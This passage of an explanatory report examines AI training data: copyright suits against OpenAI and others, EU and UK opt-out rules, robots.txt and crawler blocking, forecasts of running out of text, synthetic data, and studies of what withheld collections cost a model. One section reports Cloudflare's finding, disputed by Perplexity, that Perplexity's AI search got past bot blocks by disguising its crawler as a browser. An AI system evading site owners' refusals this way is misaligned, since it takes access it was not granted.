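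OpenAI argues that training is transformative and that ChatGPT almost never repeats articles. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The low rate supports OpenAI's defence on copying in ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't address summaries that give readers the substance of an article, or the copies OpenAI made for training. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers contend that neither training nor retrieval is fair use, and they deny giving an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from someone's conduct.

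The US government has taken OpenAI's side. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the Justice Department told Stein in September that training is fair use and that compulsory paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage. The department also called the dilution theory "deeply flawed" because it treats competition from lawful new works as an injury, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). The law professor Matthew Sag, who filed his own brief for neither party, largely agrees with the department. His *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag) highlights the department's distinction between training a model and any infringing text the model later produces.

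The Wikimedia Foundation proposed a compromise in its brief, which accepts that training was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If Stein took this view, publishers could charge for live access but not for training, and would have no leverage over how capable the underlying model becomes.

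A clear win for the publishers would greatly strengthen data holders' bargaining position. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and US law normally sets a minimum award of $750 for each infringed work. If the court counted every work separately, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, more than five times what Anthropic paid. The actual award could be far lower, because the law treats a compilation as one work, and a court might treat a newspaper issue as a compilation. In its original complaint, the Times also asked for the destruction of models that contain its articles. A data holder that could credibly threaten this could ask for much more than a licence fee. However, Williams (2026) concludes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts have not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work.

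### The European opt-out

European Union law sets a rule, while American law leaves the matter to judges. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible material for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rights holder has reserved its rights. For material on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable so that crawlers can detect it. Research organisations and cultural institutions have a separate exception that rights holders can't opt out of.

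On paper, this lets a holder issue a refusal that developers must respect, without the lawsuit over fair use that it would need in America. In practice the protection is less clear, because courts have had to decide what counts as machine-readable. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, which made a large image dataset, partly because a notice in ordinary prose on a picture agency's website did not count as machine-readable given the technology of 2021.

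A bigger difficulty is that an opt-out doesn't affect copies a developer has already made. The Reuters Institute at Oxford University reports that the collecting society for Danish news publishers sued OpenAI in 2026. The society alleges that OpenAI trained on Danish journalism until at least summer 2024 and gave publishers no way to opt out until summer 2023 at the earliest. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the institute that OpenAI does not dispute the training but won't pay.

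A German case suggests another way to hold developers to account. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. In November 2025 a Munich court found that the model had memorised them, since simple prompts made it reproduce them almost unchanged. It held that the stored lyrics were themselves copies, and that the mining exception does not cover them because memorising a song goes beyond analysing it. The judgment was open to appeal, but if higher courts upheld its reasoning, European rights holders could object to a finished model as well as to the crawling. They would have to show that the model had memorised their work, and models do not reproduce most of their training text word for word.

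*Like Company v. Google* raises the same issues at the EU Court of Justice, whose interpretations bind courts in all member states. A Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles at length. In April 2025 the Hungarian judge asked whether such a summary counts as communicating the article to the public, whether training involves copying and, if so, whether the mining exception covers it. The judge also asked who is responsible when a user's prompt produces infringing text.

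Developers could avoid European rules by training elsewhere, so the EU tried to close that gap in its AI Act. Under Recital 106, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU should respect opt-outs wherever the training took place. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts this with the US Justice Department's filing and argues that the recital's drafters meant to prevent exactly what the department defends. A recital guides interpretation and is not binding by itself, but the Act does require developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers that sign the copyright chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice also commit to obeying robots.txt, the file in which a site owner lists the crawlers that should stay away.

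British copyright law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so there is no general exception for rights holders to opt out of. In December 2024 the government proposed an EU-style exception with an opt-out, and musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it. By March 2026 ministers no longer had a preferred option.

British law may be strict, but it applies to few developers. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also ruled that Stability's image model was not an infringing copy, because its weights do not store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about song lyrics, though it was considering a different model and different evidence.

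### Keeping crawlers out

Most websites signal refusal through robots.txt, a short text file that names crawlers and the pages they should avoid. The convention dates from the 1990s. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

The use of robots.txt against AI companies grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that feed three popular training collections. In one year, new robots.txt rules put about 5% of the text in C4, one of those collections, off limits. Among C4's most actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%. Terms of service forbade crawling for 45% of C4. A site's robots.txt and terms of service often contradicted each other, so even a careful developer could not always tell what the owner allowed.

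Those measurements are now dated, and news publishers have gone much further. The marketing company BuzzStream checked 100 leading British and American news sites in late 2025 and found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that gathers training data. It found that 71% also blocked at least one that fetches pages for live answers.

Crawlers have ignored robots.txt more often over the same period. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging bots, found that the share of AI bot requests ignoring the file rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in alarming publishers, and its customers are not a random sample of the web. Castro (2026) maintains in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* that most major AI developers honour the file. Both claims can be true, because many of the requests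 that ignore it may come from small companies or hired scrapers. Some developers also make exceptions for pages that a user has asked for. OpenAI, for example, tells site owners that robots.txt may not apply when a user's question triggers the visit.

US law gives data holders little protection against crawlers that ignore robots.txt. Castro explains that courts have generally treated scraping pages that don't require a password as lawful under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking through access controls such as paywalls. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that ignoring robots.txt violated that ban, but Judge Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025 because the file is only a request and doesn't block access.

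A paywall can keep crawlers out, at least when the website's server enforces it. Many newspapers use a weaker kind, which sends the whole article to the reader's browser and then hides it with a script, so a crawler that doesn't run the script gets the full text. The Atlantic reported in 2025 that Common Crawl had collected large numbers of paywalled articles this way, and AI developers have trained on Common Crawl's archive. Subscribers can also paste articles elsewhere. The hardest paywalled material to get without permission is therefore material that few people ever see in full, such as specialist databases.

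Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, has made blocking stronger by enforcing it on its network rather than leaving it as a request in a file. Since July 2025 it has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Its pay-per-crawl service also lets sites charge crawlers. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare returns the web code 402, "payment required", with the fee. The crawler can then repeat the request with a promise to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

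This works only if Cloudflare can recognise the crawler, and a crawler identifies itself with a line of text that anyone can fake. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new websites that barred all bots and asked Perplexity's AI search service about them. The service described their contents anyway. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was visiting sites with a crawler that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this. Castro describes a proposed remedy in which each crawler would sign its requests cryptographically, so that a site could verify who is visiting and refuse anyone who doesn't sign.

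Blocking probably protects new articles better than old ones, which developers already have in their own files or in Common Crawl. This fits the explanation that publishers' blocking drove Anthropic to license AP.

### Why publishers cannot easily refuse Google

Google's crawler collects pages for its search engine, and publishers need the readers that search sends them. Google also develops frontier models. Since 2023 it has offered site owners a robots.txt setting, Google-Extended, that keeps their pages out of training for its Gemini models without affecting their search ranking. The setting does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above Google's search results, because Google treats them as part of search. To stay out of them, a publisher must give up the text preview under its ordinary search links or leave search altogether.

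Publishers' opt-outs bind only part of Google. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in a US antitrust case in May 2025 that Google had removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in one collection because they came from publishers who had opted out. He also confirmed that Google's search division could still use such material to train models for its own products.

AI search summaries reduce the traffic publishers get in exchange for their material. In the Reuters Institute's research, only a third of people said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do. But publishers lose even more by refusing Google, so fewer of them block it. At the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler, according to the institute. Google could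 therefore collect pages that its rivals could not. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said in December 2025 that Google sees 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI.

A site that admits only one crawler for search can also lose control of its material, because other companies can copy it from the search results. Reddit sued Perplexity and several scraping firms in October 2025. It said it had published a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and that the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. According to Reddit, the scrapers had copied it from Google's results pages.

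Competition authorities have begun to treat publishers' dependence on Google for search traffic as a problem of market power. In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which allows it to impose rules on the company. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews without disappearing from ordinary results. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content for its AI search features without fair payment and without a real chance to refuse. A separate opt-out would let publishers withhold pages from Google's AI without losing search traffic, but it would not make any one publisher hard to replace.

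### The case for keeping public text usable

Many people think holders of publicly readable material should not have strong power to stop developers from using it. Copyright has never covered facts or ideas, and someone who reads a newspaper can use what they learned without paying again. OpenAI applies this reasoning to models, arguing that they learn from works rather than reproduce them. Courts can still hold a developer liable when its model repeats an article, without banning training on that article.

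Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, adds that a model trained only on licensed archives would know formal prose well but handle dialect, slang and obscure technical subjects badly, because nobody sells a licence to the whole web. He also warns that countries with restrictive rules will fall behind. American organisations produced 40 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. But Castro lists data access as only one possible cause of the gap, and America's advantages in capital and computing power could account for much of it. Experiments also suggest that models lose little general knowledge when developers honour opt-outs.

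A strong right of refusal could also reduce competition. If developers had to license everything, Google and OpenAI could afford it, but a university or start-up might not. The right would then give publishers some leverage over the largest developers, but it would also shut out those developers' smaller rivals. Supporters of the right can reply that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement did not stop it from competing, and that rules could exempt research and small developers, as the EU already does for research organisations.

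Castro wants a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers that respect machine-readable opt-outs and filter out sensitive personal information. In practice this comes close to the European rule, but a developer that ignores an opt-out in Europe loses the exception that made its copying lawful. Under Castro's proposal, it would lose only the extra protection and could still argue fair use.

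## Are developers running out of text to train on?

Holders of public text can't rely on courts or crawler blocks to make developers pay for it. They could still gain leverage if developers had used up the free text and needed more. Elon Musk claimed that AI training had already exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both statements, noting that developers have built almost all of their models from the public web. The research group Epoch AI has tried to calculate when that public text will run short.

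### How the forecast works

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much useful public text exists and when the largest training runs would need all of it. The 2024 revision starts from the size of Google's search index, about 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Each of these numbers is uncertain, and a simulation that varied all of them gave a median of 510 trillion tokens.

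Much of that text is too poor to help a model. Based on filtering experiments, Epoch AI's researchers think developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without a significant loss of performance. They then adjust upwards, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Each repeat teaches it less, so they count reuse as worth at most five times the original amount. If a developer keeps a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and reuse triples their value, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. The 90% interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

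The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that pace they would reach about 330 trillion in 2028. A second method uses forecasts of computing power to estimate how much text developers could train on. Epoch AI combines the two methods and gets a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock of text, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

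The first version of the paper, in 2022, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It assumed that about half of all good training text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. Then Penedo and colleagues showed in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, and Epoch AI raised its estimate of the stock fivefold. That year, Muennighoff and colleagues showed that developers could reuse data several times without much loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. The finding about web text weakens the bargaining position of book and journal publishers, since developers can use the far larger supply of filtered web pages for general pretraining instead.

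### How much text a training run needs

A standard formula estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, and the training program performs about four more to work out the corrections. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with a fixed budget of operations gets the best model from about 20 tokens per weight. The number of weights is then the number of tokens divided by 20, and the formula becomes:

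operations = 0.3 × tokens²

A stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI's median estimate is 5 × 10²⁸, because supply and demand meet at about 400 trillion tokens in its forecast.

Most current models use far less. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. By the same rule, a run of that size needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, the figure includes post-training, so pretraining must have used even fewer operations.

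The 20-token rule gives the strongest model for a given training budget, but every extra weight makes each answer more expensive to produce. A developer that expects many users may therefore train a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests, which researchers call overtraining. With 10²⁶ operations, the rule gives a model of about 900 billion weights trained on 18 trillion tokens. Overtraining by a factor of five, or 100 tokens per weight, gives a model of about 400 billion weights trained on 41 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes fewer operations per token, so it needs only about 2.2 times as much text (the square root of five).

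The table gives the text that a run would need, in trillions of tokens, for comparison with a stock of about 300 trillion.

| Operations | 20 tokens per weight | 100 per weight (5 times overtrained) | 2,000 per weight (100 times overtrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 | 41 | 183 |
| 10²⁷ | 58 | 129 | 577 |
| 10²⁸ | 183 | 408 | 1,830 |

Epoch AI estimated that overtraining by a factor of five would bring full use of the stock of 300 trillion tokens forward to 2027, and that a factor of 100 would have brought it forward to 2025. At a factor of 100, a run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations would use the whole stock. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's forum thread, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, may have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

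Whether developers are already short of text therefore depends on how far they overtrain their largest models, which they do not disclose. An essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, puts overtraining in frontier models at up to 100 times. Villalobos and colleagues found less overtraining in larger models, because overtraining them costs more. Meta overtrained the smallest Llama 3 model by nearly 100 times and the 70-billion-weight version by only 10 times. But developers now have another reason to keep models small, because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, requires a model to generate huge amounts of text.

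Many recent models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only the active ones. Nesov guesses that about 60 training tokens per active weight is best for Anthropic's mid-sized Opus models. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then use about 32 trillion tokens.

Makers of open models publish figures that can be used to check these rules. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights, 13 billion of them active for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, or about 1,300 per active weight, with a computing budget of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For that budget, the 20-token rule would suggest only 2 trillion tokens. A frontier developer with 75 times Arcee's budget could easily use much more than 18 trillion tokens, so that figure is best treated as a lower estimate.

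DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, collected more than 32 trillion tokens for its latest model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The data listed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) total roughly 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and the developers appear to have used many sources two to six times. If the largest training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would hold about 58 trillion in 2026. The training sets for these two open models are well below that size, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have exceeded it.

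### Progress from sources other than more text

Developers can also improve models without finding more text, and for several years this is mostly what OpenAI did. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining alone. The measure is pretraining loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct token in text it has not seen. A lower loss means better prediction.

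*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, and the blog credits post-training for almost all of the gain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models also had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch AI's capability index has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

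A shortage of text would produce flat years like those in OpenAI's curve, but those years ended in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculate that the loss went from falling by about 0.022 a year to falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore went from rising by about 2% a year to rising by about 17% a year.

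This is evidence against the idea that developers' progress had stalled, but it does not settle the question for general text. OpenAI's test set comes from its own code, so a better mix of programming data in training could explain part of the gain. The test set is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, accepts the improvement as real and expects developers to keep investing in pretraining. He argues that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge. If so, post-training can't fully make up for missing text.

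Developers have also learned to get more out of the text they have. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trained small models on every combination of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text collections cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the collections after 2019 were different selections from the same source, Common Crawl, so much of the gain came from better filtering.

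The largest of those runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the result may not hold for frontier models. A small model benefits from carefully selected text because it has little capacity, while a very large one may do better with all the plausible text available. Filtering a fixed collection also has a limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress of all kinds improves efficiency about sixfold a year. If the 20-token rule held throughout, the text needed for a model of fixed ability would fall by a factor of about 2.4 each year.

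A developer that had used all the public text could still make its model larger and train it on the same text again. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computing power before the gains level off.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Developers could also get around a shortage of text by training on synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI alone was generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36.5 trillion a year, so developers can easily produce enough text. It is harder to produce text that teaches a model something it would not learn from the original data.

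Most of the synthetic text used in pretraining is rewritten human text. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI selected good web pages and had a model turn them into questions and answers, explanations in a teaching style, or denser versions of the same content. It did the same with code. Synthetic text made up more than 8 trillion of the collection's 20 trillion tokens. *RePro* (2025) rewrites web pages that ordinary filters throw away, and trains the rewriting model to stay faithful to its source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) rewards a generator for producing text that helps the specific model being trained. These methods get more training data out of human text but still need it as a starting point.

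Synthetic data can also fill gaps in specialised subjects. Nvidia added synthetic legal texts to the pretraining of a small model and raised its average score on a legal test from 64.6 to 74.7, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). A legal publisher that hoped to charge for its archive now has to compete with such material. *It's All Training* (2026) gives a recipe for building a language model from synthetic data alone.

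Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A computer can test generated code by running it, but it can't easily check whether a generated account of a medieval trade dispute is true.

The main objection to training on synthetic text is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the models degenerated quickly. A model tends to reproduce common patterns and leave out rare ones. If one document in a million mentions a certain fact, a model's output may never mention it, and then the next model can't learn it. Each generation therefore loses more knowledge, starting with the rarest.

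Other researchers think developers can avoid this danger in practice. Villalobos and colleagues list several experiments in which mixing human and synthetic text, or making the synthetic text more varied, reduced the damage. The experiments that produce collapse differ from what developers do, since DatologyAI started from human documents and developers keep the originals. This makes a sudden collapse of frontier models unlikely, but it doesn't show how much synthetic text a developer can add before the benefit runs out. Maini and colleagues (2025), who develop rewriting methods themselves, concede in *BeyondWeb* that researchers still don't fully understand when and how synthetic pretraining data works.

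### Which kinds of text are scarce

General text is not scarce enough to give most of its holders leverage. Developers may use nearly all of it within a few years, especially if they overtrain heavily, but a shortage raises the value of text as a whole, and almost every holder owns a tiny share. If the 10.8 million works in the news publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI average 1,000 words each, they total about 13.5 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of even an 18-trillion-token training set.

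Developers' spending also suggests that they aren't desperate for text. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that leading labs spent far more on computing power than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Even OpenAI's contract with News Corp costs only about $50 million a year.

The largest untapped stocks of text are private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, roughly twice the raw text of the indexed web. The few companies that control this text may have less leverage than its size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues think training on it would gravely violate users' privacy, expect social media text to be of lower quality, and calculate that using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds its own models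 and has little reason to supply a rival.

New text is scarcer than old text. Nvidia's collection of fresh code from GitHub, which runs to September 2025, holds only 173 billion tokens, about 1% of what Arcee used for Trinity Large. The web also supplies less good text in some subjects and languages than developers need. DeepSeek gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports, and DatologyAI generated about a trillion synthetic tokens in languages other than English. Academic publishers may be in a better position than newspapers when a developer needs papers that are not freely available. Developers also have a reason to keep seeking original sources, because they risk losing rare knowledge without them.

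Paying people to write general text would not be a practical way to relieve a shortage. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Commissioning data makes economic sense in much smaller quantities, when a few thousand examples from a surgeon or an engineer can teach a model a skill that it doesn't learn from web text.

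## How much does a model lose when one collection is withheld?

A holder with a thousandth of the world's text could still have leverage if that text teaches a model something it can't learn elsewhere. Researchers test this by training a model without the text and measuring how much worse it does. They have tried this with newspapers, books, medical websites and nearly all text that lacks an open licence. The models mostly keep their general abilities but lose some specialised knowledge.

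### How researchers measure a collection's value

An ablation study measures this loss directly. Researchers train two models of the same design, one with the collection and one without, and give both the same tests. The difference in scores is the collection's leave-one-out value. Both models usually train on the same number of tokens, so the second gets other text in place of the missing collection. A developer that fails to get a deal makes a similar substitution.

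Leave-one-out values can mislead when collections overlap. Suppose a developer wants two newspapers and a medical journal, and each combination raises its model's test score as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Sources used | Points gained |
|---|---|
| One newspaper | 6 |
| Journal | 3 |
| Both newspapers | 7 |
| One newspaper and the journal | 9 |
| All three | 10 |

The newspapers report mostly the same events, so the second adds only 1 point once the developer has the first. If a developer with all three sources loses newspaper A, its gain drops from 10 points to 9. Each newspaper's leave-one-out value is therefore 1, and the journal's is 3. These values add up to 5, although the three sources together produce a gain of 10.

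Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, divides the full 10 points among the sources. It adds the sources one at a time, credits each with the points gained by adding it, and averages each source's credits over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Newspaper A adds | Newspaper B adds | Journal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, journal | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A, journal, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
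| B, A, journal | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| B, journal, A | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Journal, A, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Journal, B, A | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

Shapley values suit a compensation scheme because they share out the whole gain and treat equal contributors equally, but they don't show what a source can charge. Once the developer has newspaper B and the journal, newspaper A adds only 1 point, so the developer will pay A for 1 point, whatever A's Shapley value. If both newspapers withdrew together, the gain would fall from 10 points to 3, so they can charge for 7 points if they negotiate jointly, compared with a total of 2 if they negotiate separately.

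Exact Shapley values also take too much compute for large models, because researchers must train a model on every combination of sources. Three sources need 8 models and ten sources need 1,024. Influence functions avoid this retraining by estimating mathematically how much each document helped. But they usually estimate the effect on pretraining loss, which is a poor guide to how well a model performs tasks. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, consider such shortcuts unreliable and use leave-one-out comparisons instead.

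### Norwegian books and newspapers

In late 2023, organisations of Norwegian rights holders demanded compensation for any use of their works in training. The culture ministry asked the National Library, which has digitised almost all books in Norwegian, to measure what such works add to a model. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which compared two collections. The first held 40 billion words, mostly from the web, public reports and works out of copyright. The second added about 26 billion words of protected books and newspapers, plus more foreign-language text to keep the balance between languages, for a total of 82 billion words.

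The team trained a model with 7 billion weights on each collection, for the same number of steps, and scored both models on 28 tasks such as translating, summarising and answering questions in Norwegian. The model trained on the protected text did 6.73% better on average. To find out which parts helped, the team trained the weaker model further on one portion of the protected text at a time.

| Text added | Words (billions) | Average change in score |
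|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9 | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian and newspapers | 22 | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12 | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5 | −1.40% |

Nonfiction books and newspapers overlap much as the two newspapers do in the invented example. Their separate gains add up to 9.59%, but the combined gain was only 6.52%, so a developer that already had the newspapers would get almost nothing more from the books. The figures in the table probably overstate the value of the publishers' collections, because these models also had about 16% more training than the baseline model. Fiction lowered the average but made the model's own writing more varied, and the tests did not measure creative writing.

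The advantage of protected text almost disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. They suggest that Mistral 7B may have learned from so much text that a little more hardly mattered, or that its undisclosed training data may already have included similar works. Either way, Norwegian publishers would have had little to offer a developer that started with such a model. Post-training on about 5,000 Norwegian instructions also seemed to reduce this advantage.

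Some rights holders used the results to demand a new interpretation of the agreements covering their newspapers, and the team could no longer release its original models. It removed the disputed newspapers, about a billion words, and trained new models that did about as well as the originals.

### What opt-outs cost a developer

Fan and colleagues measured how much models lose when developers honour robots.txt opt-outs. They removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, which cut the collection by 8%. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version, full and filtered.

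On ten general tests, the model trained on all the text averaged 42.5 and the model trained without opted-out text averaged 42.8, a difference that is noise. On one of the ten, a test of what pronouns refer to, removing text appeared to raise the score by more than five points, which can hardly be a real benefit. Fan and colleagues then simulated a boycott by the whole news industry by also removing text from 1,158 news publishers, which made up another 4% of the tokens. The resulting model averaged 42.6 and did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that had changed over time.

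Most of The New York Times's journalism remained after its own site was removed, because bloggers and other websites republish its articles. The share of documents that had a long passage in common with a Times article fell from 0.354% in the full collection to 0.267% after the opt-outs.

Opt-outs reduced some narrower abilities. The model trained without the blocked sites was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting claims altered to mislead. The clearest loss was in medicine. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites, then on 100 billion more with or without blocked medical sites such as WebMD and JAMA Network. Adding the medical sites raised its score on a biomedical research test from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding blocked news sites, or blocked maths and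 science sites, brought no consistent gain.

The comparison favours medicine, however, because the blocked medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for the news sites and 1.4 billion for the maths and science sites, so the experiment can't show that medical text is worth more per word. It does suggest that medical publishers could slightly harm a model by acting together, which news publishers could not do in the same tests.

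Blocking crawlers doesn't always put text out of reach. Fan and colleagues removed Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, from the training data because it blocks crawlers. But its users' posts carry an open licence that lets anyone reuse them, so a developer can lawfully get them elsewhere.

### Training on openly licensed text alone

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer uses only text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. They collected eight terabytes from 30 kinds of source, including Stack Exchange, research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, code and video transcripts. They excluded text whose licence forbids commercial use.

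Among small models trained on equal amounts of text, the Common Pile model beat models trained on earlier openly licensed collections on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored highest on most tests, but the Common Pile model scored highest on science and academic knowledge.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion weights, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They roughly matched models of the same size and training length that had used unlicensed text, including Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. Both were especially good at programming, but the one trained on 1 trillion tokens was weaker on everyday situations and practical problems. The Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sport. Reddit's users write a lot about these topics, but so do many people elsewhere on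 the open web.

Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, though. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size that trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Common Pile models on most tests. Its developer had more text and fewer restrictions, so we can't tell from this result how much of its lead came from unlicensed material. At four bytes per token, the whole Common Pile comes to about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, so a frontier developer that needed 18 trillion would have to repeat it about nine times. The 2-trillion-token Common Pile model already repeated some sources up to 16 times.

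All holders of protected text acting at once could therefore cause a real shortage, even though any one of them is easy to replace.

### Pirated books in commercial models

Outside researchers can't retrain GPT or Claude, but they can test what the finished models know. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) looked for the effects of Books3, a set of about 196,000 pirated books that a programmer had assembled for AI training. They took 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, and chose up to 100 short passages from each. They then removed a name from every passage and asked the models to fill it in. In one passage from *The Lightning Thief*, the answer was "Grover".

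Books in Books3 might be more famous than others, which would make them easier for any model to answer questions about. Jia and Nagaraj accounted for this by using publication year. Books3 contains many books from 2011 to 2014 and few published after 2018, apparently because of when pirates were most active. Jia and Nagaraj assumed that, after controlling for a book's popularity, its publication year affected a model's knowledge of it only through its chance of being in Books3. Under that assumption, publication year is what economists call an instrument, and it lets them estimate the effect of Books3 without knowing what each developer actually used.

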